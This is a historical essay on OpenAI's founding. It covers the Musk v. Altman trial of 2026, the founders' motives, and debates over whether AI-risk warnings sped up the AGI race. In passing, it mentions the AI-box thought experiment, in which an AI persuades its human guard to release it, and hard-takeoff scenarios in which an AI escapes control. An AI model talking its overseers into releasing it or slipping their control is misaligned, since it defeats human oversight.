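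The plan still lacked a scientific leader. Sutskever was an obvious choice, having been one of Hinton's two students in the auction of 2012, but he was expensive. The founders first offered researchers $175,000 a year, although Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. On 11 December, the day of the public launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and proposed raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

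When Musk read a draft of the launch announcement in November, he objected that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he gave $38 million in the first years, less than 4% of the advertised sum. The promise may still have mattered a good deal to researchers judging whether the new laboratory would last.

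OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would try to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Musk and Altman were co-chairs, Sutskever research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The donors included Peter Thiel, who had also been DeepMind's first large investor. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but they did not mention human extinction, Google or DeepMind. Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people, so these omissions are weak evidence of what the founders feared.

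### Musk v. Altman

Musk fell out with his co-founders in 2017 over who would control OpenAI, and left its board early the next year. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving the $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He claimed to have given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit, according to a judge's ruling of January 2026 quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But in an email to Altman in November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he had written that an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit was probably a better structure.

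The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the proceedings, Brockman testified that the founders first meant OpenAI to be a research arm of Y Combinator, which is consistent with the emails. The court also saw a letter in which Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money and said he was personally donating $100,000, a donation he never made.

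Excerpts from Brockman's private journal also came out in the case. Law360 reported that OpenAI then fought a request from authors and newspapers for the journal in a separate copyright suit, calling the request a "severe invasion of privacy". The passages that drew most attention date from 2017, when Brockman was weighing a future for OpenAI without Musk. They are better evidence about his quarrel with Musk than about why he joined OpenAI two years earlier.

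On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form required the jurors to stop once they found the claims out of time. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality", as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported, and he was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. The jury was also not asked whether fear of AI had led the founders to start the company.

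Musk vowed to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. He also could not appeal automatically, because part of the lawsuit was unresolved. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. By mid-August, according to Mondaq, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained in her court, and on 1 July she had appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate.

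Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had apparently not changed much by December 2026. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (26 November 2026) reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. It also said Gonzalez Rogers had closed the case, which conflicts with Mondaq's account of the remaining claims. In a separate antitrust suit that Musk's companies brought in Texas, a judge has set a jury trial against OpenAI for 15 March 2027.

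### What the founders wanted

The most useful evidence of the founders' motives is what they wrote before their 2017 quarrel, because people who fall out tend to revise their memories of why they began, and litigants choose which old emails to publish.

There is good early evidence that Altman feared misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals turn out to conflict with ours. He published his two blog posts before OpenAI existed, when he had no laboratory to promote. In November 2015 he also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Brockman wrote about wanting safe human-level AI roughly a year after leaving Stripe, also before the quarrel. But nobody in the 2015 emails sets out a programme of safety research, and the founders wrote far more about salaries, governance and the wording of the announcement.

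The fear of Google is documented equally early and appears in more of the correspondence. Altman expressed it in his email of May 2015. The following February, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017, as relations soured, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. When Musk later tried to attach OpenAI to Tesla, he argued that only Tesla could hope to rival Google, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported. He described the chance of becoming a real counterweight as small but not zero.

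Both fears were genuine, as far as anyone can tell, but someone who mainly fears misaligned AI has reason to want a few careful builders, while someone who mainly fears a monopoly wants more builders. In a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman tried to address both fears. He argued that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could restrain a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay that the Future of Life Institute also published, records his answer and attacks the plan. Having many AIs helps against a dictator, but if nobody knows how to align any of them, it is not clear why most of them would be on our side. OpenAI's founders chose a remedy that suited the fear of Google better than the fear Bostrom had written about.

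In April 2016, a reporter asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears hysterical. Musk wrote to an aide that it was wise to approach AI with caution and to make sure no company or person controlled its power, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He gave both motives before the quarrel, although he was drafting an answer for the press. His emails to colleagues about DeepMind, which he had less reason to polish, suggest that the rivalry was his greater day-to-day worry.

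Scientific ambition is easiest to see in Brockman, who had wanted to build a thinking program since his teens. Altman had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, and recalled in his first blog post that his adviser was excited because brain research suggested there might be only one algorithm left to find. Sutskever left less evidence of why he joined. Musk thought the remaining problems did not sound "super hard", and in February 2016 Sutskever explained to him which parts of human-level AI nobody yet knew how to build. Sutskever was plainly absorbed in the science, but that doesn't explain why he joined, since many researchers who share that interest stay where they are for higher pay. The founding team's willingness to turn down larger salaries suggests that something besides money drew them, which could have been either the mission or the chance to work with one another.

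Most of the evidence for a wish for control comes from 2017 or later. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that although he claimed not to want to control the final AGI, he had shown them that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the email, in which they also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive and asked about his "political goals". They wrote it during the negotiation, when they had reason to be blunt but less reason to build a public case. In a post published during the lawsuit, OpenAI claimed that Musk walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. OpenAI was describing its opponent in the lawsuit, but it supported its account with the registration of a company that Musk created in September 2017 as a possible new structure.

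The evidence from the founding itself only hints at a wish for control. Altman's June 2015 plan would have let five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the most powerful technology in history. In an early exchange about donations, listed in Tech Emails' index of the court exhibits, Musk wrote that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", though any careful donor might say that. The wish for control may also have grown out of the fear of Google rather than being a separate motive, since a person who believes that AGI will decide the future and that his rivals are untrustworthy will tend to want control for reasons he considers public-spirited.

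### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed

*Superintelligence* gave Altman arguments, and he recommended the book while repeating its main points. Bostrom also made AI risk a more respectable subject. Less than three weeks before OpenAI's launch, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described how his dense philosophical book on AI had become a best-seller. As an Oxford philosopher, he could raise the possibility of human extinction with readers who would have ignored an internet forum, and Altman could cite him to other investors without embarrassment. That respectability probably also made it easier to talk about building AGI, although most of the researchers OpenAI recruited already worked in AI.

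The book's contribution to the founders' sense of urgency is harder to establish. Altman found the danger urgent enough to demand regulation, but he thought it might be ten or a hundred years away. As examples of recent progress that had surprised him, he cited programs that captioned photographs and software that beat people at video games it had never seen. The second example was almost certainly DeepMind's Atari program. OpenAI's founders likewise opened their announcement with the recent successes of deep learning. Bostrom told them that AGI would matter enormously, but researchers' results, including DeepMind's, gave them reason to think they could start building it now.

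DeepMind therefore helped bring about OpenAI, both by being a rival to fear and by showing what was possible, so Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel may have contributed indirectly. Altman made a stronger claim in 2023, calling Yudkowsky "critical" to the decision to start OpenAI.

Little in the documents from 2015 supports this. Nobody mentions Yudkowsky or Bostrom in the archived emails from May 2015 to the summer of 2016. This is limited evidence, since two people who have read the same book need not cite it to each other, and parts of the emails are still blacked out. But Altman named Bostrom in his blog post and did not name Yudkowsky, though he could easily have done so. Brockman credited his interest in AI to Turing, and the "crisp vision" behind OpenAI to Musk and Altman.

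Yudkowsky's ideas reached Altman by several routes. In his post on regulation, Altman mentioned the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made famous by playing an AI that tries to talk its human guard into letting it out. Bostrom had also drawn on Yudkowsky's work. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts of both posts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which would become an OpenAI donor two years later. He thanked Dario Amodei "especially".

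The best-documented contact between Yudkowsky's institute and Altman before OpenAI was therefore about a plea for governments to regulate AI. Altman used the boxed AI as a reason to doubt that safeguards would work, not as a reason to build anything. He knows his own motives best, and he may have read Yudkowsky closely in those years or talked with people who had. But he acknowledged his debt to Bostrom at the time, and his debt to Yudkowsky only eight years later, in what may have been a joke at Yudkowsky's expense.

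## The case that the warnings backfired

In a 2021 thread about the social standing of billionaires, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought nothing else the people involved had done mattered by comparison, so the net effect of each of their lives was their part in this harm "plus a rounding error". On this view, Musk's rockets and electric cars are part of the rounding error. Yudkowsky believed that people working on AI had begun to cooperate and that the launch ended this. A LessWrong commenter doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. The commenter argued that countries barely manage to cooperate over nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and that AI was cheap to enter, moved fast and offered the winner a large reward.

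Yudkowsky blamed the founders, not the people who had warned them. But another effective altruist argued the same year that others shared the blame. If the launch did that much damage, the harm from playing even a small part in making AI risk a popular cause might outweigh all the good the cause had done. In an interview that year, Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, mentioned a similar worry from the scientist Michael Nielsen, who thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the claim, but said he had seen little serious discussion of it.

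Richard Ngo has since contributed much of that discussion. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he is criticising a community he belongs to. In *What just happened?*, a series of posts on the last decade of alignment research, Ngo (2026) argued that the field set out to make AI safer faster than it made AI more powerful, and mostly did the reverse. He calls this "pessimization", the habit of producing the opposite of one's stated goals, and includes himself among those at fault.

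Ngo believes that the advocates helped found the companies and hastened AGI. But he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to predict consequences on that scale. He therefore leaves open whether the warnings backfired in the strict sense. He is sure, however, that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power.

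Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes from outside the network, argued in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that the people most afraid of AGI had done more to speed it up than its open enthusiasts. Without them, Torres wrote, there "probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". The evidence includes the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky's websites and mailing lists, and the investments of Jaan Tallinn, who put money into DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

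Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Torres writes that Tallinn played "a crucial role in sparking and fueling the AGI race", but Tallinn had only a small stake in DeepMind, bought after its first round. The claim therefore rests mainly on Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, when DeepMind and OpenAI were already competing. The mailing list where Legg and Yudkowsky both wrote in the early 2000s advertised "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", so if it helped bring AGI closer, it would be odd to count that as a warning that backfired.

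### How a warning could recruit builders

The critics' argument depends on a process with three steps:

1. A warning about AGI tells the listener that AGI is possible and would be enormously powerful.
2. Some listeners believe the part about power but not the part about how hard AGI would be to control.
3. Others believe both parts, and reason that they had better build it before someone careless does.

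A warning can backfire even if most of the people who act on it do what the speaker hoped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people read a frightening book about AI. Most forget it, 47 go to work on safety, and three start AI companies. Those three companies may matter more than all 47 researchers. One reader of Ngo's posts similarly argued that drawing attention to AGI will make some people race towards it, either because the safety argument did not convince them or because they hope to win and use their influence well. The founders of AGI companies come from this group.

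### Objections at the time

Scott Alexander published his essay "Should AI Be Open?" on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. It opens with a parable in which some rich and clever people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they design a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but within a week someone builds the bomb slightly wrong and blows up half the world.

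Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were making this mistake because they worried about malice rather than carelessness. In their launch interview with Levy, they had explained how they would stop a "Dr. Evil" from misusing AI. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test his for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because skipping the tests saves years, so the only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries as he goes, anyone careless enough to skip the tests, like Dr. Amoral, can download them and switch the machine on first.

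Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because the main question would then be who owned it, and many owners are better than one. Even then, he expected governments to deal with any company that was slowly becoming too powerful, as they had threatened to break up Microsoft. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond ours in about a month, leaving no time for shared ownership to help.

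So far AI has improved over years, not in a month. Ngo, who does not admire OpenAI's strategy, thinks events have vindicated Paul Christiano, who predicted a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did. Alexander's main scenario therefore looks less likely than it did to him in 2015, though it concerns machines more capable than any that existed during those years. His closing remarks about competition look more accurate. People in the field had given him the impression that several careless teams were already racing. OpenAI seemed to him "more like an act of desperation" by people who had read Bostrom and were deeply worried. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's account, in which OpenAI's launch broke up a promising start at cooperation. If Alexander's impression was right, OpenAI joined a race that had already begun, though it could still have sped it up.

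His essay soon reached the founders. On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the danger. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The sender's name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but a LessWrong reader who went through the court documents identified him as Demis Hassabis. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a rival, but that doesn't weaken his argument.

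Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied within the hour and acknowledged the objection. He wrote that if a hard takeoff came and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was still the right short-term strategy for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune reported.

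Under Sutskever's plan, a laboratory that stopped publishing would no longer hand its discoveries to Dr. Amoral, but it would still be one more competitor in the race. Nobody in the archived emails answers Alexander's point about competition. Seven weeks later Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating a real mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that they should fill the company with "a high sense of urgency". *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early critique, argues that however dangerous DeepMind might have been on its own, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published results would help others to compete who cared less about safety than either company.

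Not all the advocates objected to openness. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that AI safety researchers disagreed about it, and thought many people were right to fear that only a few would hold the power to create AGI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) found that more openness would probably do good in the short term and that its later effects were complicated. Someone at OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the experts were undecided.

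Public criticism then became rare. Ngo knows of only a handful of discussions before ChatGPT. He recently reread one critical post and found that he had downvoted it when it appeared. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and says he was horrified by how sycophantic he had been.

### How well the process fits the founders

Most of the founders learned little from the warnings about the power of AGI. Legg and Hassabis had decided to build it by 2010, and Brockman had wanted to make a thinking program since reading Turing. The warnings mattered more to people with money. Until Hassabis mentioned it, Musk had not considered that machines might follow his colonists to Mars, and Altman got a fuller account of what was at stake from reading Bostrom.

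Still, very few people then took AGI seriously as a practical goal. Even at DeepMind, Ngo recalls, most of the researchers he met in 2018 thought the company's talk of AGI was eccentric. The advocates' circle was one of the few places where someone with this ambition could meet like-minded people and, at the Summit, a rich person willing to listen. That supports the critics' claim that the circle helped, though a circle of AGI enthusiasts who weren't worried about risk would have helped a founder just as much.

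It is harder to say whether the founders disbelieved the warnings about control. In their interview with Levy, Musk and Altman kept discussing who would use superhuman AI, "as if it were a microwave or something", as Alexander put it. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker in which he called using AI "to extend individual human wills" the most promising way to keep it beneficial. This assumes that a powerful AI will do what somebody wants. Yet Altman had explained on his blog how an AI could kill everyone without malice, and Sutskever could state the problem accurately in one sentence. Brockman also told the fact-checker that OpenAI might not share a dangerous technology immediately. The founders understood the argument of Bostrom's book, and they seem to have accepted the problem in principle and expected to solve it along the way.

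There is good evidence that the founders thought they should build AGI first, because Altman said as much in a May 2015 email to Musk. Torres blames this sort of reasoning on vanity, arguing that people who pride themselves on being cleverer and more rational than everyone else will naturally conclude that they are the safest people to build AGI.

But the founders could have learnt this reasoning from the advocates themselves. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, quotes Yudkowsky writing in 2008 about "a possible first-mover effect in superintelligence", by which he meant that the future of life might depend on the makeup of the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. If that is true, it matters enormously that the right people get there first. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, has pointed out that in about 2013 Yudkowsky's own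 institute still planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team.

Ngo answers that the institute's plan would have failed safely, because its first stage was to work out a theory of how minds reason and pursue goals, and a team that never finished the theory would never have built the machine. He is right that this was much safer than spending a billion dollars on bigger neural networks. But the plan still implied that good people should build AGI before bad ones did, and an ambitious reader might be surer than Yudkowsky was that he already knew how.

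Musk went through this process twice. According to Salon, he signed an open letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research, and four months later announced a new AI company, xAI. He already knew about AGI by then. Either he doubted that a pause would happen, or he thought he should be among the builders if it didn't.

### The $30 million grant

Ngo describes a mistake he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which a person decides that something will happen anyway, so his own contribution can hardly matter, and then contributes so much that he becomes one of the main forces behind it. Ngo's central example is Altman's email. He also cites Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI.

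Ngo cites a report by the technology news site TechCrunch that donors gave OpenAI only $133 million, which would make Open Philanthropy's $30 million about 23% of the total. It had looked like an extra 3% because OpenAI had announced a commitment of $1 billion. Musk gave only a little more than Open Philanthropy, $38 million.

The percentage depends on what the $133 million includes. Ngo describes it both as the part of the original pledge that arrived and as all the charitable funding OpenAI ever received. If it covers every donation, the grant's share is 23%. If it covers only gifts from the donors named at the launch, who did not include Open Philanthropy, the grant must be added to the total and its share falls to about 18%. Either way, the grant was a large part of OpenAI's charitable income, as Ngo says.

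The $30 million grant was a very small part of what OpenAI would eventually spend. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computers. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for AGI. The grant would have covered 0.3% of a $10 billion bill. Investors later supplied money on that scale, but in 2017 OpenAI still relied on donations, and $30 million could pay many researchers while it looked for a better source of funding.

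Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which would give it a say in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. This is a serious defence of the grant, since one vote on the board of a leading laboratory might be worth far more than $30 million to somebody worried about AGI. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the grant was too small to matter, because OpenAI was unlikely to give up a board seat for money it would not miss.

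The grant-makers were also close to the people they were funding. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships may have given Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI, but they also made it harder for him to judge impartially whether another well-funded laboratory was a good idea.

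Ngo thinks the support of respected safety people may have mattered as much as the money. OpenAI's authority on alignment came largely from the people who chose to associate with it, and without them the rest of the field could more easily have disowned its approach. This is plausible but hard to measure. OpenAI already had Musk, Sutskever and a famous launch, so young researchers could notice it without a grant-maker's approval.

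This grant is connected to the warnings through Karnofsky. By Ngo's account, Karnofsky first heard the Singularity Institute's arguments in 2007 but gave them little weight for years, partly because few impressive people endorsed them. He changed his mind after the prominent reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. So the book helped bring OpenAI a donor as well as a founder. It also helped bring AI safety its largest funder, which gave money to universities and Yudkowsky's institute as well.

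### What went wrong

Altman's conduct in 2015 counts against the view that issuing warnings at all was the mistake, and that advocates should therefore say less to everyone, including governments, about how powerful AGI would be. He took Bostrom's warning to governments before he proposed a laboratory, so something besides the warning must have determined which he put first. Without the warnings, the field would also have lacked many of its safety researchers and probably much of Open Philanthropy's money.

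Another possibility is that the advocates were right to warn people but wrong to court rich and ambitious ones. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis supports this for DeepMind. Legg remembers Yudkowsky telling Thiel that DeepMind's founders were "some of the smartest guys in the whole field" and were starting a really ambitious company. Ngo suspects that Legg's account is a loose summary, but if it is roughly right, Yudkowsky recommended DeepMind to Thiel rather than warning him about it. According to Mallaby, it was the first company Yudkowsky had ever recommended to Thiel, and the endorsement "meant a lot". An advocate could have kept giving talks about the danger without making the introduction.

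Ngo does not blame the institute much for approaching Silicon Valley, since it was reasonable to hope that people who had built impressive companies would make useful allies. He thinks Yudkowsky did better with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction with no prestige, which attracted people who could think clearly about alignment. The practical lesson would be to choose listeners for how they think rather than what they own, but this may be hard to follow. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* doubts that the advocates could reliably pass on a full understanding of the danger, because they then had no experiments to support their arguments. Someone like Musk could take up the cause enthusiastically but only half understand it. The same difficulty would arise with a minister. Ngo considers trying to make the American government take AGI much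 more seriously one of the field's current mistakes.

If the founders' own choices were to blame, the case against warning people is much weaker. Ngo holds Musk and Altman strongly culpable for OpenAI, and now attributes its founding more to a wish for power than to Silicon Valley's habit of acting quickly. On this view, the advocates should have kept warning people and been much readier to criticise the laboratories in public. Before they funded and endorsed OpenAI, they could have asked what it would do if DeepMind were ahead, or under what conditions it would stop. This would have been awkward among friends and housemates, but nobody would have had to keep quiet about AGI.

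Torres drew a different lesson, that governments should stop listening to the people who helped to start the race. In Torres's view, they helped create the danger and now want to be put in charge of managing it. That is a good reason not to put them in charge, but governments might still want to ask them where the danger lies.

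## The case that such laboratories would have come anyway

If DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed, other people might soon have founded similar companies. This replacement argument is the main answer to Torres's claim that there would probably be no AGI race without the people most afraid of AGI. It resembles the inevitability argument in Altman's email to Musk, but Altman was giving a reason to start a laboratory. The replacement argument is only about what would have happened without DeepMind and OpenAI, so someone can accept it and still think that Altman reasoned badly.

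In full, the argument runs:

1. People wanted to build AGI long before anyone organised to warn about it.
2. From 2012 neural networks worked well enough to make money.
3. Large companies therefore paid for the researchers and computers that AGI would need, and the warnings had nothing to do with it.
4. Some of those researchers or companies would have gone on from commercial products to AGI.
5. Whoever took the lead would have attracted rivals, with other reasons and other funders.
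6. All this would have happened soon enough that the world lost little time.

There are good records of who was hiring whom and for how much, but it is much harder to know whether, and how quickly, commercial research would have turned into a pursuit of AGI.

### An old ambition and a new market

The ambition to build thinking machines predated the advocates. Turing wrote about such machines in 1950, and by the end of the 1990s Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were publishing predictions of when computers would match the human brain. A student who had never heard of the Singularity Institute could get the idea from a philosophy course or a film.

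Vicarious, the other AGI company that Thiel's group backed, was founded in the same year as DeepMind. One of its founders, Scott Phoenix, had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, so he did not need an introduction to Thiel's circle. Vicarious had ties to the Summit, so it is not a clear example of an AGI company that arose independently, but it does show that DeepMind's founders were not the only people starting one.

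The example of Vicarious also shows that a company with the same aim as DeepMind would not necessarily have taken its place. The two companies shared a founding year and an investor, but Vicarious turned to software for industrial robots and never had anything like DeepMind's influence. Google's parent company bought it in 2022 for an undisclosed price. Perhaps Vicarious would have done better if DeepMind had not been competing for the same researchers.

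The market changed in the autumn of 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Researchers had reason to think that networks with more layers would do better, but training them took a great deal of computing. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained AlexNet on graphics processors, which were designed for video games. It had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. The right label was missing from AlexNet's first five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

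Any company with photographs to sort or speech to transcribe could see that this technology was useful. In December 2012 the head of Microsoft Research gave a live demonstration of instant translation from spoken English into Chinese. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska called it one of many things that Hinton's work had made possible, according to *Wired* (2013), a University of Washington notice about a magazine article.

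Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his students for a few years. They formed a company instead and held the auction in which DeepMind briefly took part. According to the account that Technology Times reprinted, only Baidu, Google and Microsoft were left when bids reached $15 million. Microsoft dropped out at about $22 million, and Baidu and Google then took the price past $40 million.

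No one involved in the sale of Hinton's three-person company to Google needed a warning about superintelligence to see what its researchers were worth. Google's winning bid was $44 million, nearly fourteen times what DeepMind had raised in its first round, although Levine's *Google Buys Neural Net Startup, Boosting Its Speech Recognition, Computer Vision Chops* noted that the company had no products or services. Google had also recently given Hinton's group a $600,000 grant. The University of Toronto's official notice of the sale, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), mentions speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding as the likely uses.

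Other companies followed, and Braun (2014) listed some of their moves in a blog post written just after Google bought DeepMind. Facebook had announced in December 2013 that Yann LeCun, another veteran of neural networks, would run its new research centre. Amazon had set up a laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Facebook is the best example of investment that owed nothing to the people warning about AI risk, because LeCun never accepted their arguments and has spent years publicly disputing them.

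Google's purchase of DeepMind is mixed evidence, since the advocates had helped the company get started. But according to eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind* (2014), Google had $56.5 billion in cash and had made eight other purchases connected with robotics in nine months. At eWeek's low figure of $400 million, DeepMind cost less than 1% of that cash. If DeepMind had not been for sale, Google would presumably have spent the money on other researchers, though not necessarily on people who wanted to build AGI.

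### Machine learning was not AGI

All these purchases came after DeepMind's founding. When Hassabis sought funding in 2010, AlexNet was still two years away, and even after it appeared, investors who liked machine learning did not necessarily like AGI. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", Altman told Bloomberg (quoted in Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*). He recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort.

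Other evidence supports Altman here, though a founder looking back has an interest in making his idea sound lonely and brave. Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would consider it, and donors seem to have paid only a small part of the $1 billion that OpenAI announced. By 2024 raising money was much easier. Sutskever left OpenAI that May to start Safe Superintelligence and, according to Dyos, raised $1 billion within three months of founding it.

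If Altman was recruiting for an AGI project in 2014, as he says, he wanted one before he wrote the blog posts asking governments to regulate AI. That would make the warnings less necessary to his ambition, though Bostrom's book also came out in the summer of 2014. He may have the date wrong by a year, since the earliest plan in the published emails dates from May 2015.

Corporate research and AGI research differ partly in motive. A company that pays for speech recognition research wants speech recognition with fewer mistakes. It has little reason to pay for a program that might one day do everything, especially if its own experts think the idea is silly. The replacement argument works only if somebody would have moved from corporate research to AGI research anyway, and the history of language models suggests that this move was not automatic.

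A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's first two, GPT-1 and GPT-2, appeared in 2018 and 2019. DeepMind was aiming at AGI and had Google's money, but its leaders paid relatively little attention to these models. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that the few people there who took AGI seriously mostly thought it would need some kind of body, if only a simulated one. One team hoped to repeat part of evolution by building a virtual world called Gaia, where programs would hunt and eat one another. DeepMind changed course after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, which he knew already had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He and a colleague began DeepMind's first large language model in 2020.

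So even a rich laboratory devoted to AGI was slow to see what OpenAI had seen, and it caught up partly by hiring someone from OpenAI. Within OpenAI, much of the push for larger models came from Dario Amodei, who led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. He argued, among other things, that safety research needed more capable models. People worried about AGI were therefore still helping to decide what OpenAI built four years after its launch.

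In *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes, the journalist Karen Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She thinks the race to build enormous models could only have started at OpenAI, given its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks large language models could have come from elsewhere, and that Hao misses this because she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough.

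Moore's law is the long-running tendency of computing to get cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, an experiment that costs $12 million today will cost $3 million in four years and $750,000 in eight. At $12 million, it may need a rich backer with unusual beliefs, but at $750,000 an ordinary research group can try it out of curiosity. This roughly limits how long the world could have gone without discovering that large language models work. It is a good argument against a delay of twenty years, but a much weaker one against a delay of three.

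But low cost alone does not always get a technology developed. A LessWrong writer who doubts that such laboratories would have come anyway notes that solar power languished for about two decades when there was little excitement or market for it. Companies could have kept using neural networks for translation and advertising for some time, and treated a chatbot that wrote fluent nonsense as a curiosity.

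### Would OpenAI's place have stayed empty?

It is easier to believe that a leading laboratory would have attracted rivals even without warnings about AI risk. Founders can usually find a virtuous reason to compete, and fear of a Google monopoly would have been enough. Musk might have had to argue for a new laboratory on different grounds, or Altman might have had to find another billionaire to fund it.

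Later events support this. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* compares laboratories on an index that combines many tests of ability. In July 2024, a model that Meta released for anyone to download scored one point below Anthropic's best. A year later, a model from Musk's xAI matched one of OpenAI's leading models. Fortune (2025) described Meta as racing Google and OpenAI to develop AGI, and buying 49% of the data company Scale AI to help.

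xAI is poor evidence, because Musk had been part of this story since his lunch with Hassabis. Meta is better, since it got there from an ordinary commercial laboratory under a chief scientist who dismissed the warnings. But more than eleven years passed between LeCun's appointment and Fortune's report, and by then ChatGPT had shown every company in the world what the prize looked like. Meta's pursuit shows that a leader soon has followers. It does not tell us how long the world would have waited for someone to lead.

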